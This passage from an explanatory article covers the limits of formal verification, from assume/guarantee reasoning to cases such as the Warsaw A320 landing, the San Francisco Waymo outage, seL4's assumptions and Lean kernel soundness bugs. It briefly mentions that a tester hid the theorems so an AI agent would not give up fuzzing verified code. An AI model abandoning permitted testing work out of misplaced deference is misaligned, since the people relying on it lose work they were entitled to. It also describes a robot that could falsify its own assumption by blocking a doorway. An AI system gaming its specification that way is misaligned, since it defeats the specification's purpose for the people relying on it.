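| Step 3 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Step 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
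| Step 6 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Abadi and Lamport argue that the choice of form doesn't affect which systems people can build. A system could take advantage of E ⇒ M only by predicting that the environment would break E, and of the middle form only by reacting to its environment instantaneously. They prefer the strictest form because it simplifies reasoning about systems that rely on each other.

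### When two systems rely on each other

Suppose one process controls a variable *c* and another controls a variable *d*, and both variables start at 0. The first process repeatedly copies *d* into *c*, and the second repeatedly copies *c* into *d*.

The *c*-process guarantees that *c* is always 0, assuming that *d* is always 0. The *d*-process guarantees that *d* is always 0, assuming that *c* is always 0. Together, these guarantees imply that both variables stay at 0, although the reasoning may seem circular. If either variable ever changed, one of them would have to change first, and the process that controlled it would have broken its guarantee while its assumption was still true.

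This argument needs the form in which M holds for one step longer than the assumption. If a guarantee could fail in the same step as its assumption, both variables might change to 1 at once without either process violating its specification, because each process's assumption would also have failed.

The circular argument fails if "eventually equals 1" replaces "is always 0", because there is no first moment at which either process breaks its guarantee. The *c*-process guarantees that *c* eventually equals 1 if *d* does, since it will copy the 1. The *d*-process gives the matching guarantee. But when they run together, each copies the other's 0 forever, so neither variable becomes 1. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission".

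Two delivery robots that meet at a doorway can have the same problem. If each is guaranteed to keep to the right as long as the other does, and both start on the right, they will stay there. But they may both wait forever if each is guaranteed only to go through eventually once the other has gone.

Abadi and Lamport's Composition Theorem gives general conditions for combining components. Roughly, engineers must show that the assumption about the outside world and the guarantees of all the components together imply both each component's own assumption and the guarantee they want for the whole system. Each proof is about a complete system with nothing outside it, so the methods for closed systems apply. The reasoning is circular, since each component's guarantee depends on its own assumption, and it works only for assumptions that are safety properties in the logicians' sense. By 1994 Abadi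 and Lamport had applied the theorem only to toy examples. They noted that most verification concerned one specific system, for which engineers don't need a general assumption/guarantee specification.

### Choosing an assumption

A guarantee applies more often when it rests on a weaker assumption about the environment, but if the assumption is too weak, no system can satisfy the specification. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) gives an example with an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two devices may use a shared bus (a set of wires that carries data inside a chip). The arbiter must eventually grant every request, and it must never grant access to both devices at once. A third party can lock the bus, and while it is locked the arbiter must not grant access to either device.

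| Assumption | Can any arbiter give all the guarantees? | What happens if someone locks the bus briefly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No, because the bus might stay locked forever | There is no arbiter to consider |
| The bus is never locked | Yes | The arbiter no longer has to keep any guarantee |
| The bus always becomes unlocked again eventually | Yes | All the guarantees still apply |

Under the assumption that the bus is never locked, a tool can generate an arbiter automatically, but after a single brief lock the arbiter no longer has to meet its guarantees. It may still work well, or it may grant both devices access at once. Under the weaker assumption that every lock eventually ends, the arbiter must keep all its guarantees through any number of temporary locks. Georgescu and colleagues report that an earlier repair tool missed this solution. It dropped both the assumption and the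 rule against granting access while the bus is locked, so its arbiter could ignore the lock altogether.

The weaker assumption also has a drawback, because "eventually" sets no deadline. A lock that lasts a month satisfies it, and the arbiter may leave a request waiting all that time. An observer could never say that the assumption has failed. If the devices need access within a second, engineers must assume a limit on how long a lock lasts, and a longer lock will then break that assumption.

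Georgescu and colleagues warn that engineers may choose an assumption because it makes a specification achievable, even if it describes the real environment badly. This mismatch cannot be detected from the proof. The generated arbiter, for example, is correct whether third parties lock the bus once a year or every few seconds.

A system can also make its own assumption false. Suppose the specification requires the delivery robot to eventually deliver each parcel, assuming that people eventually clear the corridor. The robot may prevent them from clearing it by parking across a narrow doorway. The assumption is then false, and the specification no longer requires a delivery. Abadi and Lamport's point that a system would have to predict the environment's failure doesn't apply here, because the robot causes the failure.

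*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) uses an established test for this problem. The test keeps the assumptions but replaces the guarantee with one that nothing can satisfy. A controller can then win the game only by forcing the environment to break an assumption, so if a winning controller exists, the assumptions need review.

Conner and colleagues also compared several ways of writing specifications for robot controllers, in settings that included a coffee-maker, a simulated warehouse-style robot and a quadcopter. A specification is realizable if some controller can satisfy it in every environment that meets its assumptions. With one way of handling failed actions and retries, some realizable specifications produced controllers that could get stuck in a loop and never reach the goal. Their software therefore checks every generated controller for such loops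 before turning it into a program a robot can run.

### The weakest sufficient assumption

Engineers can also use a tool to work out which assumption a component needs. Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (2002), start from the "most general environment", which can perform any action at the component's interface in any order and may refuse any service the component requests. They regard a check against this environment as too pessimistic on its own, since a component may fail it and still work well where it is actually used. Their tool reports that the component satisfies the property in every environment or in none, or it produces the weakest sufficient assumption, which is true in exactly those environments where the property holds.

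In their example, a component takes a lock before it changes a shared variable and releases the lock afterwards. Other software can use the same lock and the same variable. The property is that the component and the other software never access the variable at the same time. The tool works out the assumption as follows:

1. It combines the component with the property and marks as an error every state in which both are accessing the variable.
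2. It works backwards. If the component could get from some state to an error by its own internal steps, that state also counts as an error, since no environment can prevent it. If the starting state becomes an error, the property fails in every environment.
3. It collects the sequences of environment actions that might lead to an error, and forbids them. All other sequences remain allowed.

The resulting assumption requires other software to hold the lock whenever it accesses the variable. Giannakopoulou and colleagues describe this as a game too, but with the roles reversed. The component tries to reach an error, the environment tries to prevent it, and the assumption contains all the environment's winning strategies.

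Giannakopoulou and colleagues applied the tool to control software for K9, an experimental NASA Mars rover. One developer suspected that the code might violate a rule about a shared variable but could not produce a case in which it did. The model of the component and the property had 524 states, and the tool reduced it to an assumption with 7. They then found that the design of the rest of the software satisfied this assumption. Because the environment was also software, they could prove the assumption instead of taking it on trust. One stage of the method takes exponential time in the worst case, though this did not happen with the rover.

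*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a conventional controller steers by those estimates. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it. Nobody has a good mathematical model of everything the camera might see, so Păsăreanu and colleagues leave out the camera and the network. They let the estimates take any values, then compute which sequences keep the aircraft safe.

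In the coarsest version, the network has 9 possible outputs, the controller and aircraft together have 99 states, and the assumption has 7 states. In the finest version, there are 303 possible outputs and 92,709 states, and the tool took about 82 seconds on a laptop to produce an assumption with 301 states. The aircraft can stay safe even if some of the network's estimates are wrong. It starts near the centre line, pointing straight ahead, and 3 of the 9 possible estimates in the coarsest version lead the controller to go straight on. If the network gives only those three, the aircraft stays safe.

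Păsăreanu and colleagues then used the network's errors on 11,108 images to estimate how often it would break the assumption. The probability of a breach approached 1 as the journey grew longer, for both a more accurate network and a less accurate one. After a breach, the network's estimates no longer guarantee that the aircraft will stay on the taxiway, though it may still stay on it. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose checking the assumption while the aircraft is moving.

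### Checking decisions instead of outcomes

Engineers may have no useful model of the environment for a robot that searches collapsed buildings, but they can still prove facts about how the robot makes decisions. They put the decision-making into a separate program that explicitly records its goals and what the sensors have reported. A model checker gives this program every possible combination of sensor reports, true or false, and follows every decision that results, so the environment is unrestricted.

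Engineers might prove in this way that the robot leaves an area only if its records show that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. If the sensors miss someone under rubble, the robot records the area as empty and leaves. The property is still true, because it is only about the robot's records. To prove that the robot either finds the survivor or leaves an area that really is empty, engineers have to assume that its sensors detect everyone.

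Such a proof rules out accidents in which the robot has the right information but makes the wrong decision. After an accident, investigators can therefore concentrate on the sensors and the designers' assumptions. But a survivor under the rubble can still come to harm if the sensor data or those assumptions are wrong.

### What "any environment" covers

In all these methods, "any environment" means any sequence of events that the model can express. Module checking of the drinks machine covers every possible queue of customers, but it assumes that each customer picks a drink and never walks away while the machine is waiting, because the environment must always leave at least one branch. The check can also cover queues in which some customers walk away, but only if engineers think of that possibility and add it to the model as another event.

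A weakest assumption has the same limit because, as Păsăreanu and colleagues point out, it is weakest only relative to a chosen set of events at the interface. If the set contains only the network's estimates, the assumption is stricter than one that can also refer to the aircraft's true position. For some systems, no assumption about the chosen events is enough. The assumption neither forbids nor allows events outside the set, such as a burst tyre.

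If a model of Abadi and Lamport's circuit allows only a 0 or a 1 on each input wire, a model checker can cover every input sequence the model allows, however long, without ever trying a voltage of 1/2.

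## How real events fall outside the verified model

One evening a cleaner mops the corridor outside the hospital kitchen. On the wet floor, the delivery robot's brakes slow it by only 0.5 metres per second every second instead of 2. The robot still covers up to 1 metre before the brakes act, but braking from 2 metres per second now takes 2²/(2 × 0.5) = 4 metres, so its maximum stopping distance grows from 2 metres to 5.

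Suppose a sensor reading shows a trolley just over 2 metres ahead. The program lets the robot drive on, as the specification allows, and orders it to brake at the next reading. By the time the brakes act, the trolley may be only 1 metre away. The robot then hits it at

√(2² − 2 × 0.5 × 1) = √3 ≈ 1.7 metres per second

Kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so the robot still has three quarters of the energy it had before braking.

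The proof is still valid, but it assumes that the brakes slow the robot by at least 2 metres per second every second. That assumption is false in this corridor, so the proof doesn't show that the robot will stop in time there.

*Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems* (Aniculăesei, 2024) describes hazards of this kind, which arise without a fault in any part of the system. Engineers often add monitors that check whether a system meets its requirements, but these cannot detect a broken assumption that nobody has written down. Such a monitor would report a problem only when the robot hit the trolley.

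A false assumption is one of at least five ways in which real events can escape a proof:

| What went wrong | Example with the delivery robot | What engineers must correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An assumption was false from the start | Cleaners had always mopped that corridor in the evening, but nobody measured its grip when wet | The assumption, or where the robot may go |
| An assumption was true, but the world changed | The hospital lays a smoother floor a year later | The assumption, and the routine for rechecking it |
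| The model had no variable for what mattered | The wheels carry bacteria from one ward to another | The model |
| The proved property was weaker than what people wanted | The robot hits nothing but parks across a fire exit | The property |
| The assumptions contradicted one another, or the model was wrong in some other way that left the proof empty | In the model, every obstacle moves out of the robot's way | The model, and then the proof |

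A single event may belong in several rows. The distinction is still useful because a better proof can fix an empty proof, but no further proof about the program can establish how slippery a floor is.

### Signs of landing at Warsaw

When an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993, its spoilers and thrust reversers stayed locked for nine seconds because only one of its two main landing gear legs had compressed. *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) reconstructs the forces on the aircraft to explain why it showed so few signs of being on the ground.

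The aircraft weighed about 58.8 tonnes. When its nose wheel touched down at 149 knots, the wings were still carrying an estimated 49.5 tonnes, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing one main leg took 6.3 tonnes, so that was enough for one leg but not for two. Leyman estimates that even with the wings level, the aircraft would have needed about 4 more seconds to slow down enough for both legs to compress.

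The spoilers could also deploy if the wheels on both main legs were turning fast enough. But the left wheels were still in the air, and Leyman argues that the right ones were aquaplaning, or sliding on a film of water without gripping the runway.

The braking logic relied on the assumption that an aircraft on the runway soon shows one of these signs, which had never been true for every landing. Leyman calculated that the logic would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots when they expected sudden changes in the wind, but Lufthansa's allowed 20, which reduced the margin from 8 knots to 3 in winds that might reach 30 knots. At 50 feet, the aircraft was flying 29 knots above its normal approach speed.

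Leyman also calculated how far along the runway the aircraft would have stopped if one thing had been different:

| Change | Distance from the start of the runway |
| --- | --- |
| None | About 3,160 m |
| Braking begins without the delay | 2,745 m |
| The tyres do not aquaplane, so braking also begins sooner | About 2,350 m |
| Airspeed and tailwind stay within Lufthansa's limits, so braking also begins sooner | 2,225 m |

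The aircraft had about 2,830 metres available, so any of these changes would have kept it on the runway. Leyman concludes that there is little point in singling out one cause.

Leyman mentions no formal proof of the braking logic. After the accident, Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, applied formal methods by rewriting the crew manual's description of the brakes in a precise notation, which helped to identify ambiguities and gaps. Proving that the software met its specification would not have prevented the accident, because the software did what the specification required. But a proof that the aircraft could always brake after landing would have needed an explicit statement linking landing to compressed landing gear legs, and someone reading that statement might have asked at what speeds it was true.

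Engineers can have good reasons for assuming too much about a system's environment. In *Our assumptions will very likely be wrong; the unexpected will probably occur*, Fisher (2023) says they sometimes simplify the environment to suit their tools or because they cannot describe all of it. They may also assume too much by accident. Fisher advises them to make their assumptions explicit in every case, and to verify what the system will do when it meets something unforeseen.

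### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of junctions, where other cars had to swerve around them.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But the cars sometimes ask a person at a remote centre to confirm that a choice is safe. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller outages.

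Published figures for the stalled cars differ. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. But The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's data list 1,593 stoppages and that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

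Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. Suppose they were all on duty and each check took one minute. If only one car sent a request, it would get an answer after a minute, but if 800 cars sent requests at once, the last would wait more than 11 minutes. The real delays are harder to work out because Waymo declined to tell city officials how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

The assumption that help comes quickly had been true when fewer cars needed it at once. A model of a single car could not represent this change because it has no variable for the number of other cars waiting. Testing one car at one dark junction would probably not have revealed the problem either, since a single car usually gets through.

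The requests for help also had a common cause, so a model that treated them as independent would have given a long queue a very low probability. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, though Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

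The power cut shows what a proof about one car could leave out. It is not a case of a failed proof, since Waymo's account does not mention formal proof. Waymo has since changed the system so that it can tell the whole fleet about a regional outage. Wang reports that a car at a dark traffic signal during such an outage no longer needs to ask for help.

### A Wi-Fi proof that survived an attack

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point (the device that provides the network) to set up a fresh encryption key. In 2005, researchers proved that this exchange, called a handshake, keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack that can expose what people send, even though it contradicts neither result.

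The attack works as follows:

1. The phone installs the key after receiving the third message, and sends a reply.
2. The attacker blocks the reply, so the access point sends the third message again.
3. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets its packet counter.

The phone encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of numbers calculated from the key and the counter. After the counter resets, the phone reuses the same streams. An attacker who knows or guesses the contents of one packet can then work out the contents of another encrypted with the same stream, without learning the key.

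Users wanted nobody else to be able to read their traffic. In 2005, researchers proved the weaker property that nobody else learns the key, but their proof did not cover when a device may install it. Device makers fixed the problem by preventing devices from reinstalling a key already in use, and the proof needed no correction.

A weak property can make a proof much easier. In an extreme example from *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016), one component of a robot can output only "good" or "bad". Its programmers can easily prove that it always chooses "good", but the rest of the robot determines what actually happens. Jilk also considers a more realistic rule, "never kill a human", written as a list of forbidden methods and weapons. A proof might show that the robot never uses anything on the list, but no such list can be complete.

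### Proofs that accept a faulty controller

Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2024) show in *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* how a program that would crash a car can have a formally valid proof of safety. They modelled two faulty controllers for automated driving, without using a real car, and proved both safe with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

In both models, one program requests an acceleration, and a safety controller either passes the request on or overrides it by braking hard. The car must never pass the position of an obstacle. The model assumes that the obstacle is always far enough away for the car to stop. This assumption seems reasonable, because no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears right in front of a moving car.

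The first controller checks only whether the car might reach the obstacle before the next check. It doesn't ask whether the car will still be able to stop after that. Selvaraj and colleagues give an example with one second between checks:

1. The car is standing still, 1 metre from the obstacle. Even at its maximum acceleration of 2 metres per second every second, it would cover only 1 metre before the next check. The controller lets it go.
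2. The car accelerates at 1.8 metres per second every second. A second later it has covered 0.9 metres and is moving at 1.8 metres per second. It has 0.1 metres left, but at a braking rate of 3 metres per second every second it needs 0.54 metres to stop.
3. The model applies its assumption again. The obstacle must be at least 0.54 metres away, so the model discards every history in which the obstacle has stayed where it was. In the histories that remain, it has moved further down the road.

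The controller passes because the model excludes cases in which the car approaches a stationary obstacle too fast. A monitor that checked this assumption on a real car would not help much, since it would raise the alarm only after the car had come too close.

The proof succeeded because it used a weak invariant, which required only that the car had not passed the obstacle. Selvaraj and colleagues add a condition that whenever the invariant is true, the model must allow the obstacle to stay where it is. A stronger invariant, that the car always has room to stop, meets this condition and is much like the invariant for the delivery robot. The faulty controller does not preserve this stronger invariant, so the proof fails. A corrected controller, which also checks that the car will have room to stop after the next second, can be proved safe.

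In the second faulty model, the program that requests acceleration never makes the car travel further than its braking distance before the next check. Together with the assumption about the obstacle, this prevents a collision whatever the safety controller does. Engineers can detect this problem by deleting the safety controller from the model and repeating the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the original proof was not evidence that the controller works.

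In the worst case, the assumptions contradict one another, and any requirement can be proved, as with a contradictory specification. Engineers can rule this out by proving that the model has at least one run that meets the requirement. But the second faulty model passes this check, so they also need the test with the controller removed.

Selvaraj and colleagues applied their conditions to an existing verified model of the European Train Control System and found neither error. The conditions detect proofs that are empty in these two ways, but they cannot show whether a real car slows by 3 metres per second every second.

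### Bounding the effects of unforeseen events

A designer may not need to foresee an event if its effects stay within limits that the proof already covers. The proof about the delivery robot assumes a minimum braking rate and does not refer to water. If the engineers had set that rate at 0.5 metres per second squared, the proof would have covered the mopped floor. It would also have covered spilled soup, worn tyres and causes nobody had thought of, provided the robot could still brake at that rate.

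The engineers would pay for this with a less useful robot. It would have to start braking when an obstacle was 5 metres away, which might often bring it to a halt in a busy corridor. Alternatively, they could keep the 2-metre rule and reduce the robot's speed *v* until

0.5*v* + *v*²/(2 × 0.5) ≤ 2

This gives a top speed of about 1.18 metres per second.

The minimum braking rate is still an assumption about the world. If cooking oil reduces the rate to 0.2 metres per second every second, even the slower robot can hit an obstacle at about 0.9 metres per second. A lower minimum covers more floors but makes the robot slower still. Engineers have to measure how often braking on real floors falls below the minimum. The A320's braking logic also had a limit, 23 knots above the normal approach speed, which the aircraft at Warsaw exceeded.

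Engineers can also limit the harm a machine is able to do. Suppose the robot weighs 50 kilograms and its motor and gears cannot drive it faster than 0.4 metres per second. Its kinetic energy on a level floor is then at most

½ × 50 × 0.4² = 4 joules

A 50-kilogram delivery robot moving at 2 metres per second has 100 joules of kinetic energy. At 0.4 metres per second it has 4 joules, regardless of the sensor, the program or the grip of the floor. If engineers can show that a 4-joule collision injures nobody, they no longer have to assume that the sensor will detect a child who runs out of a doorway. At the lower speed, deliveries will take about five times as long.

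This argument needs fewer assumptions about what might happen in the corridor, but it adds others:

- **Weight:** if staff load the robot with 150 kilograms of linen, its energy at the same speed rises to 16 joules.
- **Level ground:** if the robot tips over the edge of a staircase and falls 1 metre, it lands with about 490 joules even when empty.
- **Injury:** a gentle bump may knock over a patient on crutches. A robot that keeps pushing can also crush someone against a wall at almost no speed, so engineers need a separate limit on force.
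- **Other harm:** a robot that stops across a fire exit can endanger people without touching them.

A stationary car has no kinetic energy, but the power cut in San Francisco shows that it can still cause harm. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

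According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo also says that its cars have 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in the city than human drivers do. Even if correct, that figure does not measure harm from delayed ambulances. Nor does a limit on each car limit the effect of the whole fleet, because several hundred stopped cars can help to bring traffic across a city to a halt, even if each one alone would only inconvenience the drivers behind it.

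A limit may also stop a machine from taking an urgently needed action. At Warsaw, the lock meant to prevent reverse thrust in the air also prevented it on the runway, and the crew could not override the lock.

Jilk doubts that limiting what an intelligent machine can do will ever guarantee good outcomes. Nobody can fully predict the consequences of its actions, so Jilk sees no clear line between limits that are strict enough and limits that leave gaps. This seems too pessimistic for a well-understood harm such as a collision with a light, slow robot, because engineers can calculate the energy of the impact and measure its effects. But if the robot stops in a doorway, the consequences depend on who needs to get through, which engineers cannot calculate from the robot's weight and speed.

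## What every proof takes on trust: compilers, runtimes, hardware and proof checkers

The delivery robot's engineers proved that a loop in its source code correctly finds the shortest of 360 distances and compares it with 2 metres. The robot can't run source code directly, so a compiler has to translate it into processor instructions. A runtime library has to supply services such as memory, and an operating system has to start the program on time and pass it the sensor's readings. An error in any of these can prevent the robot from braking even though the loop is correct.

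The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the proof to apply to the running robot. It includes tools used only during development, such as the program that checked the proof.

| Layer | What the engineers trust | An error that would escape the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | Its readers understood what it means | It compares the distance with 2, but the sensor reports centimetres |
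| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | It accepts a proof about a loop that ends one reading early |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code describes | The machine code leaves out the comparison |
| Runtime library | Its functions behave as the proof describes | A function reserves too little memory for a scan |
| Operating system | It runs the program on time and protects its memory | Another program overwrites the shortest distance |
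| Hardware | The processor behaves as its manual describes | A memory chip changes a stored digit |

Designers can make the trusted base smaller. *How to Prevent Disasters* (Jackson, 2010) describes a proton therapy centre whose software had to block the beam if someone opened the treatment room door. The software also logged the event, and if the logging failed, it abandoned the safety action. So patients depended on the logging code as well, though the room also had a hardware safety system. Jackson's group proposed a separate unit for the emergency stop button, so that stopping the beam would depend on fewer parts of the existing software.

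### The assumptions behind seL4

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls memory and keeps other programs apart. Its developers have proved that its C code meets its specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they take as given:

- **Assembly code:** about 340 handwritten lines on ARM processors are correct. They mainly handle entry to the kernel and exit from it.
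- **Boot code:** about 1,200 lines load the kernel properly and put it into a consistent starting state.
- **Hardware:** the processor behaves as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions.
- **Hardware management:** the assembly code correctly manages the caches, which hold recently used data and addresses, so they don't affect what the kernel does.
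- **Direct memory access:** no device that can write to memory by itself, without going through the processor, overwrites the kernel.
- **Side channels:** the model includes every route by which information can leak. Only the proof of confidentiality needs this assumption.

The developers say they know the assumption about side channels is false. Their proof covers leaks through the kernel's own storage but not through timing, so a program could still learn a secret from how long an operation takes. They also point out a weaker step in their treatment of virtual memory, which separates programs from one another. They had to work out for themselves which conditions to prove in that step, and the proof checker could not detect a missing one.

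The original 2009 proof of seL4 also assumed that the compiler was correct. On some processors, a set of tools now proves that the compiled program matches the C code, so engineers have to trust those tools instead of the compiler. The developers consider two of the tools less trustworthy than Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant they used for the C code. Users need to check which results apply to their hardware, because not every property has been proved for every platform.

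If the delivery robot ran on seL4, a laser scanner that writes readings straight into memory could overwrite the kernel. The engineers would need to prove that the scanner's driver prevents this.

The developers argue that assumptions are not defects, because a complete list of them lets reviewers focus on a few small pieces of code instead of many thousands of lines. This is a good argument for the software on the list, since the developers have already proved an earlier version of the boot code correct and other groups have verified assembly code. It is less reassuring for hardware, because a single item covers an entire processor.

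Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks published in 2018, showed the risk of assuming that hardware behaves as modelled. Processors save time by carrying out instructions before it is clear whether the program needs them. Even if the processor discards the results, traces remain in its caches, and an attacker can use them to work out secret data. Coopersmith (2026), in a message to a security mailing list, points out that formal proofs did not defend against these attacks because processors behaved differently from the models. Neither attack contradicts seL4's confidentiality proof, which covers only the channels in its model. But someone who knew only that seL4 had been "proved not to leak secrets" would have expected more protection than the proof gave.

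### What researchers found in verified software

Several studies have searched for errors in software developed with proofs. Their results help show which parts of the trusted base fail in practice.

Tokeneer controls the door to a secure room using an identity card and a fingerprint. The US National Security Agency commissioned it as a model of careful development. The company Praxis wrote about 120 pages of formal specification and used proof tools on the code. According to Jackson, by 2010 researchers had found five defects in the code and some problems with the requirements, but none in the design.

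Praxis had argued only informally that the design met the security requirement. Jackson's group began translating the design into Alloy, a language with a tool that searches automatically for counterexamples. They found an error in the security property and another in the rule for unlocking the door, which did not check a timer if the user withdrew the card after the time limit. People had read both statements in formal notation without noticing the errors.

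*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the rest, that compiler was probably at fault. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams.

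One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of its translation correct. In every other compiler, Yang and colleagues found errors in the middle section, which rearranges programs to make them faster. They found none in CompCert's, even after about six years of processor time. The bugs they did find were outside the proved part or in its assumptions:

- Six were in the front end, which reads the C code and which nobody had verified. One test program asked whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. The compiled program answered no.
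- Two came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. An instruction had room for a 16-bit number, which can be no lower than −32,768, but the model set no limit. CompCert therefore produced an instruction containing −44,432. The assembler, a separate program that turns such instructions into binary code, rejected it.

CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, Csmith could no longer make the development version produce wrong code.

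Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers hold copies of the same data and follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, and used a tool that lost or duplicated network messages and made disk operations fail. They found 16 bugs:

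| Location | Bugs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved data before it had safely written the new data, so a crash in between lost both |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the program that searched for proofs crashed, an IronFleet tool reported that the code had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not rule out carrying out the same request twice |

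IronFleet's server guarded against repeated requests. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers confirmed this but did not consider it a bug, because they understood the consistency property differently.

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. In one case, a function translated automatically from verified code ran out of stack memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered what the function would return but not how much memory it would need.

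None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, though Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. They also sampled 555 bug reports from four unverified systems over one year, and 12 of those concerned protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were larger, had many more users and had their bugs counted differently. But they conclude that verification made the protocols more reliable.

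They explain that a programmer's mistake in verified code survives only if another mistake, in the specification or the tools, hides it. The connecting code had no such protection. It was often only a few hundred lines long, so testing it thoroughly was practical, and the test kit that Fonseca and colleagues built could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

A more recent case is lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. AI agents wrote both the program and its proofs in Lean, which is a programming language and a proof assistant. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* presents the main theorem, which states that for any data *d* of less than 2³⁰ bytes (about a gigabyte), and at every compression level,

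decompress(compress(*d*)) = *d*

In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break a program that had been proved correct in Lean. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that an AI agent would not give up when it learned that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that try huge numbers of unusual inputs, for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code.

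The fuzzers found an overflow in Lean's runtime library. When a program requested an extremely large block of memory, the calculation of its size could wrap round to a small number, and the program could then write past the end of the block it received. The error affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. The fuzzers also crashed the part of lean-zip that opens archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. It tried to reserve as much memory as a file's header specified without checking that figure against the file's real size.

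The theorem covers only files that lean-zip itself has compressed, but a program that opens files from the internet must also handle damaged or malicious files from other sources.

### When the proof checker is wrong

In a proof assistant, complicated software may help to find a proof, but a much smaller program, called the kernel, checks every step. This kernel is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. If it is correct, an error in the rest of the software may waste time but can't produce a false theorem. A kernel has a soundness bug if it can accept a proof of a contradiction. As with a contradictory specification, someone could then "prove" anything, including that the delivery robot always stops in time.

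The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Mathematicians have tried to prove it for nearly a century. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof in Lean, produced with the help of AI. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it.

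The kernel had failed to check part of a nested inductive type, a complicated kind of data definition. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes a postmortem reporting that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July. Lean's developers published a fix an hour after the report.

Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, concludes that rechecking the proof with independent software, in this case nanoda, was not enough to expose this flaw. According to Lean's release notes (2026), nanoda did not have the same bug. It had an unrelated one, which its developers had only recently fixed, and a proof could exploit both.

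Lean's developers corrected other errors that summer. Lean's notes for 22 July describe a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It did not affect the procedure that the developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest. Lean's notes for 21 August list several more problems, which independent checkers caught in some cases but not in others:

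| Error that could let Lean accept a false proof | Independent checkers |
| --- | --- |
| The kernel stored earlier answers in a way that could change later ones | nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| The kernel could misjudge whether an expression was a proposition | nanoda accepted the false proof too, though Lean's developers believe that another checker, Lean4Lean, would not |
| A counter in the runtime library could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were safe |
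| Old versions of an arithmetic library could give wrong answers in rare cases | Checkers that don't use this library would catch the error |

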